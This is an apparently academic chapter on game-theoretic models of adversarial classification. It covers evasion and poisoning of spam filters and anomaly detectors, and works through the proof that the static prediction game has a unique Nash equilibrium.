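# Game-theoretic models of adversarial classification and their extension to anomaly detection

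## Classifiers, anomaly detectors and the games played against them

Adversarial classification is the part of machine learning that deals with classifiers someone is trying to fool. The usual examples are spam filters, network intrusion detectors and systems that watch for credit-card fraud. In each case one party builds a model from past data, and other people, who know that some such model exists, shape the data it will have to judge next. Since 2004 researchers have described this contest as a game between a defender, who chooses the model, and an attacker, who alters data to get past it. (Some papers call them the learner and the data generator.)

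Most learning methods assume that training data and test data come from the same probability distribution. Spam breaks this assumption because spammers adapt to the filters. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, recall that simple filters worked well until spammers began to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Once filters caught these tricks, spammers found others. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, describe how intruders write attack scripts with detection systems in mind, and how card thieves adjust how much they charge and at which shops. The test distribution therefore depends on the model, whereas ordinary drift in the data would happen whatever filter was running. Refitting the model on newer mail deals with drift, but it also gives spammers a new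 filter to work around.

Small changes to spam messages can make a filter much less accurate. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) let an attacker insert one word typical of legitimate mail into each spam message sent to a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. The attack reduced average accuracy from 0.886 to 0.761 and raised the average share of spam that got through from 0.19 to 0.50, though the last figure varied widely between repetitions.

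### Models with and without examples of attacks

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples. Write each one as a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ describes a message or a network connection and $y_i$ is $+1$ if it is malicious and $-1$ if it is legitimate. A linear classifier computes a score $f_w(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$, in which $\phi$ turns the observation into a list of numerical features and the parameters $w$ give each feature a weight. The sign of the score is the verdict. To choose $w$, the defender minimises

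$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\ell\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big) + \rho_D\,\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly a score fits its label. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, $\ell(z,y) = \log(1+e^{-yz})$, which is about 0.69 at a score of zero, 0.05 at a score of 3 on the correct side and 3.05 at a score of 3 on the wrong side. The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-yz)$. The positive factors $c_i$ let the defender treat a lost business email as worse than a delivered advertisement. The final term, the regulariser, penalises large weights to limit how closely the model fits chance patterns in the sample, and $\rho_D$ sets its strength.

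A one-class detector has no labelled attacks, that is, no examples with $y = +1$. The recipe above is then useless, because nothing in the sum stops the score from going negative everywhere, and a model with such a score never raises an alarm. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) explains that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that the few that do rarely cover all the forms an anomaly can take. Detectors therefore model normal behaviour and flag departures from it. If $p^+$ is the probability density of normal observations, the anomalies are the points where $p^+(x) \le \tau$ for some small threshold $\tau$. This definition does not depend on malice, so a rare but honest transaction counts as an anomaly, and a fraud that looks like everyday shopping does not.

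The simplest detector measures distance from a centroid. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, define it by the mean of the training points and a threshold $\theta$:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j, \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } \|x-c\| > \theta .$$

The one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, introduced, separates the mapped data from the origin by a hyperplane with as wide a margin as possible:

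$$\min_{w,\xi,b}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i - b \quad \text{subject to}\quad w^\top\phi(x_i) \ge b-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0 .$$

The detector flags $x$ if $w^\top\phi(x) < b$. The slack variables $\xi_i$ let some training points fall on the wrong side of the boundary, with a penalty. Schölkopf and colleagues proved that $\nu$ is an upper bound on the share of training points that fall on the wrong side, so with $\nu = 0.05$ and a thousand points, at most fifty do. The defender can thus set a rough false-alarm rate in advance.

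Support vector data description, or SVDD, encloses the data in a small sphere. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, developed the method, and Chang, Lee and Lin write its optimisation problem as

$$\min_{R,a,\xi}\ R^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad \text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(x_i)-a\|^2 \le R^2+\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0,$$

with an alarm whenever $\|\phi(x)-a\|^2 > R^2$. Here $a$ is the centre, $R$ the radius and $C$ the price of leaving a training point outside. The three detectors are close relatives. With a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that depends only on the distance between two points, SVDD and the one-class support vector machine give the same solution. Kloft and Laskov also point out that the centroid detector is the special case of SVDD in which the permitted share of outliers is one.

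*On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) describes a detector by its rejection function $r(x)$, the probability that it flags observation $x$. For a hard detector, $r(x)$ is always 0 or 1. If normal observations follow the distribution $P$ and attacks follow $Q$, the false-alarm rate is $\mathbb{E}_P[r(x)]$, which must stay below a limit $\delta$, and the miss rate is $1-\mathbb{E}_Q[r(x)]$. The defender can estimate the false-alarm rate from normal examples, but not the miss rate, which depends on the attacker's choice of $Q$. Most one-class methods fall back on low-density rejection, which flags the observations least probable under $P$ until the false-alarm rate reaches its limit.

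The names for these settings are not consistent. Ruff and colleagues call all such methods unsupervised. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) notes that "semi-supervised" has two meanings and that most methods under that name use only labelled normal examples. The distinction that matters against an attacker is whether the training data are clean. Strictly speaking, a one-class detector is trained on examples that the defender takes to be normal, while an unsupervised detector is trained on unsorted data, which are usually assumed to contain a small proportion of anomalies (*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, 2020). Some methods come in both forms. *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2023) contrasts two versions of Deep SVDD, in which a neural network supplies the mapping $\phi$. One version trades the radius of the sphere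 against the number of training points left outside, and the other assumes that all the training data are normal. If the training data for a centroid detector are wrongly assumed to be normal, and 5% of them are attacks lying ten units from the normal mean in one direction, the centroid moves half a unit towards the attacks.

### Evasion, poisoning and kinds of game

An attacker can alter the inputs to a trained model, which is called evasion, or the data from which a model learns, which is called poisoning. Against a centroid detector, an evader might pad a malicious request with ordinary content until it lies within $\theta$ of the centre. A poisoner would send harmless-looking requests from just inside the boundary, so that the centre moves towards the planned attack when the operator retrains. Kloft and Laskov stress that operators have to retrain because normal traffic changes, and that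 they commonly do so on unverified data. A poisoner only needs to be able to add to the training data and does not need access to the data already stored.

Disguising data to evade a classifier can also make them less useful to the attacker. A spam message, for example, may be so heavily disguised that it no longer sells anything. Models of the game represent this loss as a transformation cost, a penalty for moving data away from their original form. A weight $\rho_A$ sets how much this penalty counts for the attacker.

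Such games differ in timing. In a simultaneous game, neither player knows the other's move, and the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium: a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a sequential game, one player commits first and the other sees that choice and replies optimally, which leads to a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues consider the assumption of a fully informed second mover too pessimistic for most uses, because email providers and card companies do not publish their security measures in full. Kloft and Laskov are more pessimistic about anomaly detectors, because an attacker who listens in on the protected application can collect roughly the same normal data as the defender and so reconstruct the detector.

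Games also differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and the defender does best to minimise its worst-case loss. Many real conflicts are non-zero-sum. For example, a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam with almost no false alarms, and neither aim is the exact reverse of the other.

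A game may have no equilibrium if each player must choose a single option. Suppose a filter has time to scan either the links or the attachments of a message, and an attacker can hide malicious code in either. The defender loses 1 if the filter misses code in a link and 3 if it misses code in an attachment, and the attacker gains the same amount.

| Defender's loss | Attack by link | Attack by attachment |
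|---|---|---|
| Scan links | 0 | 3 |
| Scan attachments | 1 | 0 |

If the defender scans links, the attacker uses an attachment. The defender then prefers to scan attachments, and the attacker goes back to links, so no cell of the table is stable. The game has an equilibrium if the players can use mixed strategies, meaning they randomise their choices. At this equilibrium, the defender scans attachments with probability 3/4 and links with probability 1/4, the attacker uses a link with probability 3/4, and the expected loss stays at 0.75 if either player alone deviates. Dritsoula et al. (2017) observe that most games in the literature on intrusion detection and the allocation of security resources have a unique equilibrium in mixed strategies, and that none of those games had captured the full complexity of adversarial classification.

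### From best replies to equilibria

Dalvi and colleagues were the first to treat adversarial classification systematically as a game. In their model, the attacker can alter only malicious messages, incurs a cost for each feature changed, and earns a reward for each message that gets through. They wanted to compute a Nash equilibrium but judged this intractable in general. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ possible messages and $2^{2^n}$ possible classifiers, so five features allow more than four billion classifiers. They stated that an equilibrium always exists in one special case, where every change is either impossible or costs one unit, and left open whether one always exists in general.

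They instead computed a short sequence of best replies. The defender first trains a naive Bayes filter on mail that the attacker has not altered. For each spam message that this filter would catch, the attacker finds the lowest-cost set of changes that brings its score below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than the reward. The defender then replies with a new classifier. For each message that arrives, this classifier adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the attacker would have turned into it, and uses the sum in place of the old estimate.

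They tested the method on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the mildest of three penalties for false alarms, the plain filter missed 94 spam messages without an attack. When the attacker could add up to twenty words to each message, the plain filter missed all 481, while the classifier built to anticipate attacks missed 93. When the attacker could only replace words with synonyms, the plain filter missed 408 and the other classifier missed 164. In these tests, however, the defender knows the attacker's costs and method exactly, and the attacker assumes the defender is unprepared. Rios Insua and colleagues object to this kind of assumption across the field because attackers work hard to conceal such information.

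The attacker and defender did not settle on fixed strategies either when Dalvi and colleagues let them keep responding to each other. In the word-adding test, the innocent words that the attacker inserted in one round became common in spam, so they no longer helped disguise it in the next. The attacker dropped them, and they soon looked innocent again. The defender's average utility alternated between two values, much as the players cycle through the table above.

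Other researchers avoided the question of what attackers want by preparing for the worst. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, imagine an opponent who may set $K$ features of every example to zero. The defender minimises, together with a regulariser, the sum over all examples of the worst-case hinge loss

$$\max_{\alpha_i}\ \max\big(0,\ 1-y_i\,w^\top(x_i\circ(1-\alpha_i))\big), \qquad \alpha_{ij}\in\{0,1\},\ \ \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=K,$$

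where $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\alpha_{ij}=1$ marks a deleted feature. The worst deletion is easy to find, because it removes the $K$ features that contribute most to the correct verdict, and the whole problem becomes a quadratic program that standard software can solve. The solution favours evenly spread weights. Take a spam message with three features, all equal to 1. The weights $(3, 0.3, 0.2)$ and $(1.5, 1, 1)$ both give it a score of 3.5, but after the loss of the strongest feature the scores are 0.5 and 2, and only the first incurs a hinge loss.

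Globerson and Roweis trained their classifier on fifty messages from each of two spam collections, and it made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine. On mail from one author's inbox, the advantage disappeared once about twenty features had been deleted, when both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class. The deletions in these tests were random, so the results are good evidence that the classifier can handle missing features but weaker evidence that it can resist a spammer.

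A worst-case defence can also be too cautious, since it guards against harm that no attacker has a reason to cause. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, therefore defined the static prediction game, in which each player has a separate cost function and both move at once. If the game has several equilibria and the players prepare for different ones, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for both. Kanzow found a flaw in the 2009 proof that the equilibrium is unique, and in 2012 Brückner and colleagues replaced the proof with a theorem that covers versions of logistic regression and the support vector machine.

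These results assume that the defender has labelled attacks to learn from and that the attacker starts from those same examples and transforms them. A one-class defender has no labelled attacks, so the model has none for the attacker to transform. El-Yaniv and Nisenson set up a zero-sum game for this case, in which the attacker picks a whole distribution of attacks, but Rios Insua and colleagues found far less adversarial work on unsupervised learning than on classification. Does a game against a one-class detector still have a unique equilibrium? If so, can the defender compute it, and does the resulting detector catch more attacks in practice?

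## The static prediction game and when it has a single equilibrium

In the static prediction game, the defender chooses the weights $w$ of a linear classifier while the attacker chooses how to alter the data the classifier will receive. Brückner and colleagues looked for conditions under which this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, because only then can each player predict what the other will choose.

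### The players and their costs

The defender wants to minimise its expected loss on future mail. It cannot calculate this loss, because future mail depends on what the attacker does, but it has a training sample of $n$ labelled messages. The model therefore represents the attacker's move by the effect it would have on this sample. The feature vector of message $i$ changes from $x_i$ (short for $\phi(x_i)$ from here on) to $\dot{x}_i$, and the label $y_i$ stays the same. The altered sample only stands in for future mail, which arrives after both players have moved.

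The defender and the attacker then minimise, respectively,

$$\theta_D(w,\dot{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{D,i}\,\ell_D\big(w^\top \dot{x}_i, y_i\big) + \rho_D\,\Omega_D(w),$$

$$\theta_A(w,\dot{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{A,i}\,\ell_A\big(w^\top \dot{x}_i, y_i\big) + \rho_A\,\Omega_A(x,\dot{x}).$$

The defender's cost is the training objective from the previous section, computed on the altered messages. The attacker's cost has the same form. Its loss $\ell_A$ measures how much a given score hurts the attacker, and $\Omega_A$ is the transformation cost, such as the average squared distance between the original and altered feature vectors. The weights $c_{D,i}$ and $c_{A,i}$ are positive and sum to one for each player, and the two players can weight the same message differently.

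The model treats all mail senders as a single player, so "the attacker" here includes honest senders. Brückner (2012) defends this in *Prediction Games*, a doctoral thesis on the same model, by arguing that senders do not compete with one another because each only wants its mail to arrive. The thesis also defends using a one-shot game. Spammers typically rent networks of hijacked computers for each campaign and want every campaign to be profitable, so they are unlikely to sacrifice one campaign to learn about the filter for the next.

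The players' aims conflict only in part. Suppose that the defender uses the logistic loss $\ell(z,y)$ and that the attacker's loss is $\ell(z,-1)$, which is large whenever a message gets a high score, whatever its true label. A spam message with a score of 2 then gives the defender a loss of 0.13 and the attacker a loss of 2.13, and a score of −2 swaps these losses. But a legitimate message with a score of 2 gives both players a loss of 2.13, because a false alarm hurts the sender as well as the provider. The regularisers also keep the players' interests from being directly opposed, since only the attacker is penalised for rewording a message and the defender gains nothing from that penalty.

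### What the players have to know

Brückner and colleagues consider it rational to play an equilibrium strategy only if both players move at the same time, both know the two cost functions and the two sets of possible choices, each tries to minimize its own cost, and the game has a unique equilibrium.

Whether the players move at the same time depends on the application. Brückner's example of simultaneous moves is a provider that filters its customers' outgoing mail. A spammer has to guess what the filter looks like before sending anything, because the provider is likely to block the account if the guess is wrong. The provider has to guess the spammer's move too, since other providers may block its servers if spam gets out. If a security company instead releases a filter at intervals for users to install, spammers can study each release, and the sequential game of a later section applies.

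The assumption about knowledge is harder to satisfy. To compute the equilibrium, a defender needs values for $\rho_A$, which measures how much rewording hurts the attacker, and for how much each message matters to the attacker. Rios Insua and colleagues' objection that attackers hide such facts applies here. The assumption of self-interest can also fail. Brückner and Scheffer warn that if an attacker is willing to accept a worse outcome for itself to cause harm, the equilibrium strategy may leave the defender worse off than a worst-case defence would.

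### Why several equilibria would be dangerous

A very small game shows what can go wrong when there is more than one equilibrium. Let the sample consist of one legitimate message with a single feature, say how formal its wording is, and let its original value be a neutral 0. The defender chooses a weight $w$ for this feature and the sender chooses a new value $\dot{x}$. With the logistic losses above, half the squared distance as the transformation cost and $\rho_D=\rho_A=0.2$, the costs are

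$$\theta_D = \log(1+e^{w\dot{x}}) + 0.1\,w^2, \qquad \theta_A = \log(1+e^{w\dot{x}}) + 0.1\,\dot{x}^2 .$$

Both players want the product $w\dot{x}$ to be negative. It is negative when the filter counts formality as a sign of spam and the sender writes informally, or when the filter counts informality as a sign of spam and the sender writes formally. Setting the two slopes to zero gives three equilibria: $w=1.18$ with $\dot{x}=-1.18$, $w=-1.18$ with $\dot{x}=1.18$, and $w=\dot{x}=0$. At the third, each player's cost is 0.69. The table gives each player's cost when each player takes its value from either of the other two.

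| Cost to each player | Sender writes informally ($\dot{x}=-1.18$) | Sender writes formally ($\dot{x}=1.18$) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter penalises formality ($w=1.18$) | 0.36 | 1.75 |
| Filter penalises informality ($w=-1.18$) | 1.75 | 0.36 |

If the players prepare for different equilibria, each player's loss is almost five times as high as if they had prepared for the same one. The defender would then have done better to ignore the feature, since $w=0$ gives a loss of 0.69 whatever the sender does. This ratio grows as regularisation weakens. With $\rho_D=\rho_A=0.01$, each player's loss is about 140 times as high under a mismatch as under a match.

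The problem in this example comes from the players' common interest. They are like two people who meet in a corridor and both want to avoid a collision, but have no way to agree on a side.

### Why at least one equilibrium exists

Brückner and colleagues first prove that the game has at least one equilibrium if it meets the following requirements:

- Both losses are convex in the score and have continuous second derivatives.
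- Both regularisers have continuous second derivatives and are uniformly strongly convex, which means that they curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction.
- Each player's set of possible choices is non-empty, convex and compact. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a compact set in ordinary space is bounded and includes its boundary.

The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For any fixed move by the attacker, the defender's cost is a sum of convex losses and a strongly convex regulariser, so it has a single minimum and the defender has exactly one best reply. The same holds for the attacker, because the score $w^\top\dot{x}_i$ is linear in $\dot{x}_i$ once $w$ is fixed. Both best replies change continuously with the opponent's move. Replacing each move in a pair with the best reply to the other maps a compact convex set continuously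 into itself, so by the theorem at least one pair stays unchanged. Each move in that pair is the best reply to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Brückner illustrates this with two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1. In the unit square, one player's best replies form a curve from the bottom edge to the top, and the other's form a curve from the left edge to the right, so the curves must cross. In the thesis's example they cross three times, giving three equilibria, one of which is worse for both players than another.

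The earlier game of links and attachments had no equilibrium without randomisation because each player had only two options, with nothing in between. Convex sets add intermediate options, but they do not suit every kind of data. For example, a feature that records whether a word occurs is either 0 or 1, but a convex set that contains both values must also let the attacker choose 0.4. According to Brückner and colleagues, this extra freedom would typically make the defender more cautious than is optimal, though still less cautious than a worst-case defence.

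It also matters that the attacker changes the feature vectors and not the raw messages. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) point out that if the attacker changed the raw inputs, many non-linear feature maps would make the attacker's cost function non-convex, and the game might then have no equilibrium. The drawback of working with features is that the attacker's best choice may not correspond to any message that someone could write.

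### Rosen's condition for uniqueness

In the formality game, each player's cost is strongly convex in that player's own choice, but there are still three equilibria. Ruling this out requires examining how the two costs interact. We can do this with a result from *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965), which proves that every game in a certain class has only one equilibrium. Rosen's players maximise concave payoffs, so the signs change when players minimise convex costs.

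The first step is to collect the slope of each player's cost with respect to that player's own choice in one long vector, the pseudo-gradient:

$$g_r(w,\dot{x}) = \big(r_0\nabla_w\theta_D,\ \ r_1\nabla_{\dot{x}_1}\theta_A,\ \ldots,\ r_n\nabla_{\dot{x}_n}\theta_A\big).$$

The numbers $r_0,\dots,r_n$ can be any positive constants, because multiplying a player's cost by a positive constant does not change that player's best choice. Each message has its own constant because Brückner and colleagues replace the attacker with $n$ attackers, one for each message, who all share the cost function $\theta_A$. This replacement does not change the equilibria, because the cost is convex and the attacker can choose each altered message independently of the others.

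Write $u$ and $v$ for two different pairs of moves, each pair strung together into a single vector. Rosen's condition is that, for some fixed choice of the constants and all such $u$ and $v$,

$$\big(g_r(u)-g_r(v)\big)^\top(u-v) > 0 .$$

To see why this condition allows at most one equilibrium, suppose that $u$ and $v$ were two different equilibria. At $u$, no player can lower their cost by moving towards $v$, so $g_r(u)^\top(v-u)\ge 0$. The same reasoning at $v$ gives $g_r(v)^\top(u-v)\ge 0$. Adding the two inequalities gives $(g_r(u)-g_r(v))^\top(u-v)\le 0$, which contradicts the condition.

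Checking the condition for every two pairs of moves would be impractical, but it is enough to look at derivatives. The pseudo-Jacobian $J_r$ is the matrix of derivatives of the pseudo-gradient:

$$J_r(w,\dot{x}) = \Lambda_r\begin{bmatrix}\nabla^2_{w,w}\theta_D & \nabla^2_{w,\dot{x}}\theta_D\\[2pt] \nabla^2_{\dot{x},w}\theta_A & \nabla^2_{\dot{x},\dot{x}}\theta_A\end{bmatrix},$$

where the diagonal matrix $\Lambda_r$ multiplies each player's rows by the matching constant. The blocks on the diagonal describe how each cost curves in the player's own choice, and the other two describe how each player's slope changes when the opponent moves. Rosen's condition holds if $J_r$ is positive definite at every pair of moves, which means that $z^\top J_r z>0$ for every non-zero vector $z$. (If the value can also be zero, but never negative, the matrix is positive semi-definite.)

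In the formality game, with $r_0=r_1=1$, the pseudo-Jacobian at $w=\dot{x}=0$ is

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.2 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The vector $z=(1,-1)$ gives $0.2-0.5-0.5+0.2=-0.6$, so the matrix is not positive definite. Each player's own curvature, 0.2, is positive but too small to outweigh the interaction between the players.

### The uniqueness theorem

Brückner and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium if it meets the requirements for existence and three more conditions.

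1. **Equal curvature.** The two losses have the same second derivative, $\ell_D''(z,y)=\ell_A''(z,y)$, at every score $z$ that the players can produce and for both labels.
2. **Enough regularisation.** The regularisation weights satisfy
$$\rho_D\,\rho_A \;>\; \tau^2\,\frac{c_D^\top c_A}{\lambda_D\,\lambda_A}.$$
3. **Separable transformation costs.** Either the players give every message the same weight, $c_{D,i}=c_{A,i}$, or the slope of $\Omega_A$ with respect to one altered message does not depend on the other altered messages.

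In the inequality, $c_D^\top c_A=\sum_i c_{D,i}c_{A,i}$ measures how far the players care about the same messages. The numbers $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_A$ are the smallest eigenvalues that the matrices of second derivatives of $\Omega_D$ and $\Omega_A$ take anywhere in the players' sets. In other words, they are the curvature of each regulariser in its flattest direction. The last symbol is

$$\tau = \sup\ \tfrac12\,\big|\ell_D'(z,y)+\ell_A'(z,y)\big|,$$

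the largest value, over all attainable scores and both labels, of half the sum of the two slopes. If the losses always pulled in exactly opposite directions with equal force, $\tau$ would be zero and any positive regularisation would do. The value of $\tau$ is large when both players strongly want the same change in a score, as they do for a legitimate message that the filter blocks.

The proof sets $r_0=1$ and $r_i=c_{D,i}/c_{A,i}$ and splits the pseudo-Jacobian into three matrices, $J_r=J^{(1)}+J^{(2)}+J^{(3)}$. To prove that $J_r$ is positive definite, it is enough to show that $J^{(2)}$ is positive definite and that the other two are positive semi-definite. Let $z=(z_0,z_1,\dots,z_n)$, where $z_0$ is a small change in $w$ and $z_i$ is a small change in message $i$.

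**The curvature of the losses.** The matrix $J^{(1)}$ contains all the terms with second derivatives of the losses. If these derivatives are equal, with common value $\ell_i''$ for message $i$, then

$$z^\top J^{(1)}z = \sum_{i=1}^n c_{D,i}\,\ell_i''\,\big(z_0^\top\dot{x}_i+z_i^\top w\big)^2 .$$

The bracketed expression is the change in the score of message $i$ when both players make their small moves. A convex loss has $\ell_i''\ge 0$, so the sum cannot be negative and $J^{(1)}$ is positive semi-definite. Without equal curvature, the square becomes a product of two different factors, which can be negative. Suppose the defender's loss is curved for some message but the attacker's is not. If the defender's move raises the message's score by 1 and the attacker's lowers it by 2, the product is $(1-2)\times 1=-1$.

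However, this matrix can never be positive definite. If the defender shrinks the weights slightly while the attacker enlarges every feature vector in the same proportion, no score changes to first order and the sum is zero. Something else must rule out movement in this direction.

**The regularisers against the slopes.** The matrix $J^{(2)}$ combines the guaranteed curvature of the regularisers with the first derivatives of the losses:

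$$z^\top J^{(2)}z = \rho_D\lambda_D\|z_0\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\rho_A\lambda_A\|z_i\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^n c_{D,i}\big(\ell_{D,i}'+\ell_{A,i}'\big)\,z_0^\top z_i .$$

The first two terms are positive unless nothing moves. The last can take either sign, and it is the source of the trouble in the formality game. Brückner and colleagues add the matrix to its transpose, rescale the result and compute its eigenvalues. The smallest is

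$$\rho_D\lambda_D+\rho_A\lambda_A-\sqrt{(\rho_D\lambda_D-\rho_A\lambda_A)^2+\sum_i c_{D,i}c_{A,i}(\ell_{D,i}'+\ell_{A,i}')^2}\,.$$

The eigenvalue is positive exactly when the sum under the root is less than $4\rho_D\rho_A\lambda_D\lambda_A$. By the definition of $\tau$, that sum is at most $4\tau^2c_D^\top c_A$. Under the regularisation condition, the eigenvalue is therefore positive and $J^{(2)}$ is positive definite.

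The matrix $J^{(3)}$ contains the curvature that the regularisers have beyond that of their flattest direction. Subtracting the smallest eigenvalue times the identity from a symmetric matrix leaves a positive semi-definite matrix, but $J^{(3)}$ may not be positive semi-definite, because the constants $r_i$ multiply the rows for different messages by different amounts. For example, the matrix with all four entries equal to 1 is positive semi-definite, but if its second row is multiplied by 9, the vector $(2,-1)$ gives $4-2-18+9=-7$. $J^{(3)}$ is positive semi-definite if the costs are separable, because no entries then link different messages, or if the weights are equal, because every $r_i$ is then 1. With the usual squared distances, $J^{(3)}$ is zero.

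The sum of the three matrices is therefore positive definite at every pair of moves, Rosen's condition holds, and the equilibrium is unique.

The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so a game that fails them may still have only one equilibrium. In the formality game, the three equilibria merge into one as soon as $\rho_D\rho_A$ reaches 0.25. If both players can choose any number between −2 and 2, then $\tau$ is 0.98, and the theorem guarantees uniqueness only when $\rho_D\rho_A$ exceeds 0.96.

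### The error in the 2009 proof

Brückner and Scheffer had published a theorem with weaker conditions in 2009. It required strictly convex regularisers and convex, twice differentiable losses, one increasing and the other decreasing with the score. They claimed that the equilibrium was unique under these conditions, however weak the regularisation. Kanzow found a flaw in the proof in 2010, according to a preprint by Brückner and colleagues.

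The 2009 proof also split the pseudo-Jacobian into parts and showed that the eigenvalues of the parts were positive or at least not negative. For symmetric matrices this would have been enough. But the pseudo-Jacobian is generally not symmetric, because its upper rows come from the defender's cost and its lower rows from the attacker's. Two small matrices show what goes wrong:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad A+B=\begin{bmatrix}2&4\\4&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

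Both eigenvalues of $A$ are 1, and so are those of $B$, but the eigenvalues of $A+B$ are 6 and −2. A sum of matrices with positive eigenvalues can therefore have a negative eigenvalue. $A$ is not positive definite either, since $z=(1,-1)$ gives $z^\top Az=1-4+1=-2$. Rosen's condition requires positive definiteness, which the 2009 proof had not established.

The 2012 proof repairs both faults. Equal curvature makes $J^{(1)}$ symmetric, and its quadratic form is a sum of squares. $J^{(2)}$ need not be symmetric, so the proof correctly tests for positive definiteness by adding the transpose before taking eigenvalues. Positive definiteness, unlike positivity of eigenvalues, is also preserved when the matrices are added. The repair requires equal curvature and a lower bound on $\rho_D\rho_A$, neither of which appeared in 2009. The faults leave the 2009 claim without a proof but do not show that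 it is false.

The new theorem is broader than the 2009 theorem in one respect, because it does not require the losses to move in opposite directions. It therefore applies to a model in which false alarms harm both honest senders and the provider. The 2009 theorem excluded such common interests, and in Brückner and Scheffer's experiments the attacker could alter only spam.

### What the conditions mean in practice

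Equal curvature is the most restrictive of the conditions, and Brückner and colleagues call it crucial. Two functions with the same second derivative can differ only by a straight line, so once the defender has picked a loss, the attacker's loss for each label must be the same function plus a straight line. The logistic loss satisfies this condition because $\log(1+e^{z})=\log(1+e^{-z})+z$. But a realistic estimate of what a blocked message costs a spammer need not satisfy it. If the spammer loses a fixed sum for each blocked message, for instance, the true loss is a step function, which is not even convex. The weights $c_{A,i}$ are less restricted and can make one message matter to the attacker a hundred times as much as another.

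Brückner and colleagues suggest choosing a loss for the defender that depends only on $yz$, such as the logistic or the hinge loss, and giving the attacker the same loss with the sign of the score reversed. This works for the logistic loss because its curvature is symmetric about a score of zero. It does not work for the hinge loss, even after smoothing, because the defender's loss bends where $yz=1$ and the attacker's where $yz=-1$, so the curvatures do not match. A support vector machine needs a loss that bends around zero instead.

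Rota Bulò and colleagues require the product of the two players' guaranteed curvatures to exceed a bound on the whole interaction between them, including the part that equal curvature would have made harmless. This replaces the condition that the curvatures match. They prove uniqueness for players who randomise, but the same algebra works for players who do not. Their condition allows very different losses but usually needs more regularisation, because the interaction grows with the size of the weights and the feature vectors. In the formality game, with choices between −2 and 2, their test guarantees uniqueness only if $\rho_D\rho_A$ exceeds 1.21, compared with 0.96 under the original theorem.

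If the attacker's penalty for altering messages is halved, so that $\rho_A$ halves, the defender has to double $\rho_D$ to keep the guarantee of a single equilibrium. If all weights are $1/n$, the transformation cost is the average squared distance $\frac1n\sum_i\frac12\|\dot{x}_i-x_i\|^2$ and the defender's regulariser is $\frac12\|w\|^2$, then $c_D^\top c_A$ and $\lambda_A$ are both $1/n$. The regularisation condition then becomes $\rho_D\rho_A>\tau^2$, which does not depend on the sample size. The next section uses this to derive a simple rule for logistic regression. Unequal weights can make the condition much stricter. If both players put almost all their weight on the same message out of a thousand, the bound on $\rho_D\rho_A$ rises almost a thousandfold.

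Brückner and colleagues consider this reasonable. If the attacker can change the data a great deal, the training sample represents future mail poorly, and a defender who fits it closely will get a poor model anyway. Rota Bulò and colleagues are less convinced. They think playing against a simulated attacker helps because it pushes the classifier's boundary closer to the legitimate messages, so that a spammer has to imitate them more carefully. Heavy regularisation of the defender weakens this effect, and so does a high $\rho_A$, which stops the simulated attacker from moving far. Forcing a unique equilibrium may therefore produce a worse filter. The objection is strongest where the defender secures uniqueness by raising $\rho_A$, because $\rho_A$ is supposed to describe a real attacker. If it is overstated, the guarantee applies to a different game from the one the defender is playing.

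The separability condition is mild by comparison. Any transformation cost that adds up separate distances between each original message and its altered version satisfies it, but a cost shared between messages does not. For example, spammers often generate many messages from one template, and once they have rewritten the template, changing the second message takes almost no extra effort. Modeling this while keeping the guarantee would require giving both players the same weight for every message.

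Even a standard support vector machine can fail the requirements. It usually adds a constant offset $b$ to the score and leaves $b$ out of the regulariser. The regulariser is then flat in the direction of $b$, so $\lambda_D$ is zero and no finite amount of regularisation satisfies the bound. Rota Bulò and colleagues note that dropping the offset, as Brückner and colleagues do, or adding a small penalty $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}b^2$ would restore the guarantee. They do neither in their own version of the game, because a support vector machine with an unpenalised offset rarely has more than one solution, and they preferred to give up the proof of uniqueness rather than change the classifier.

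## Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine

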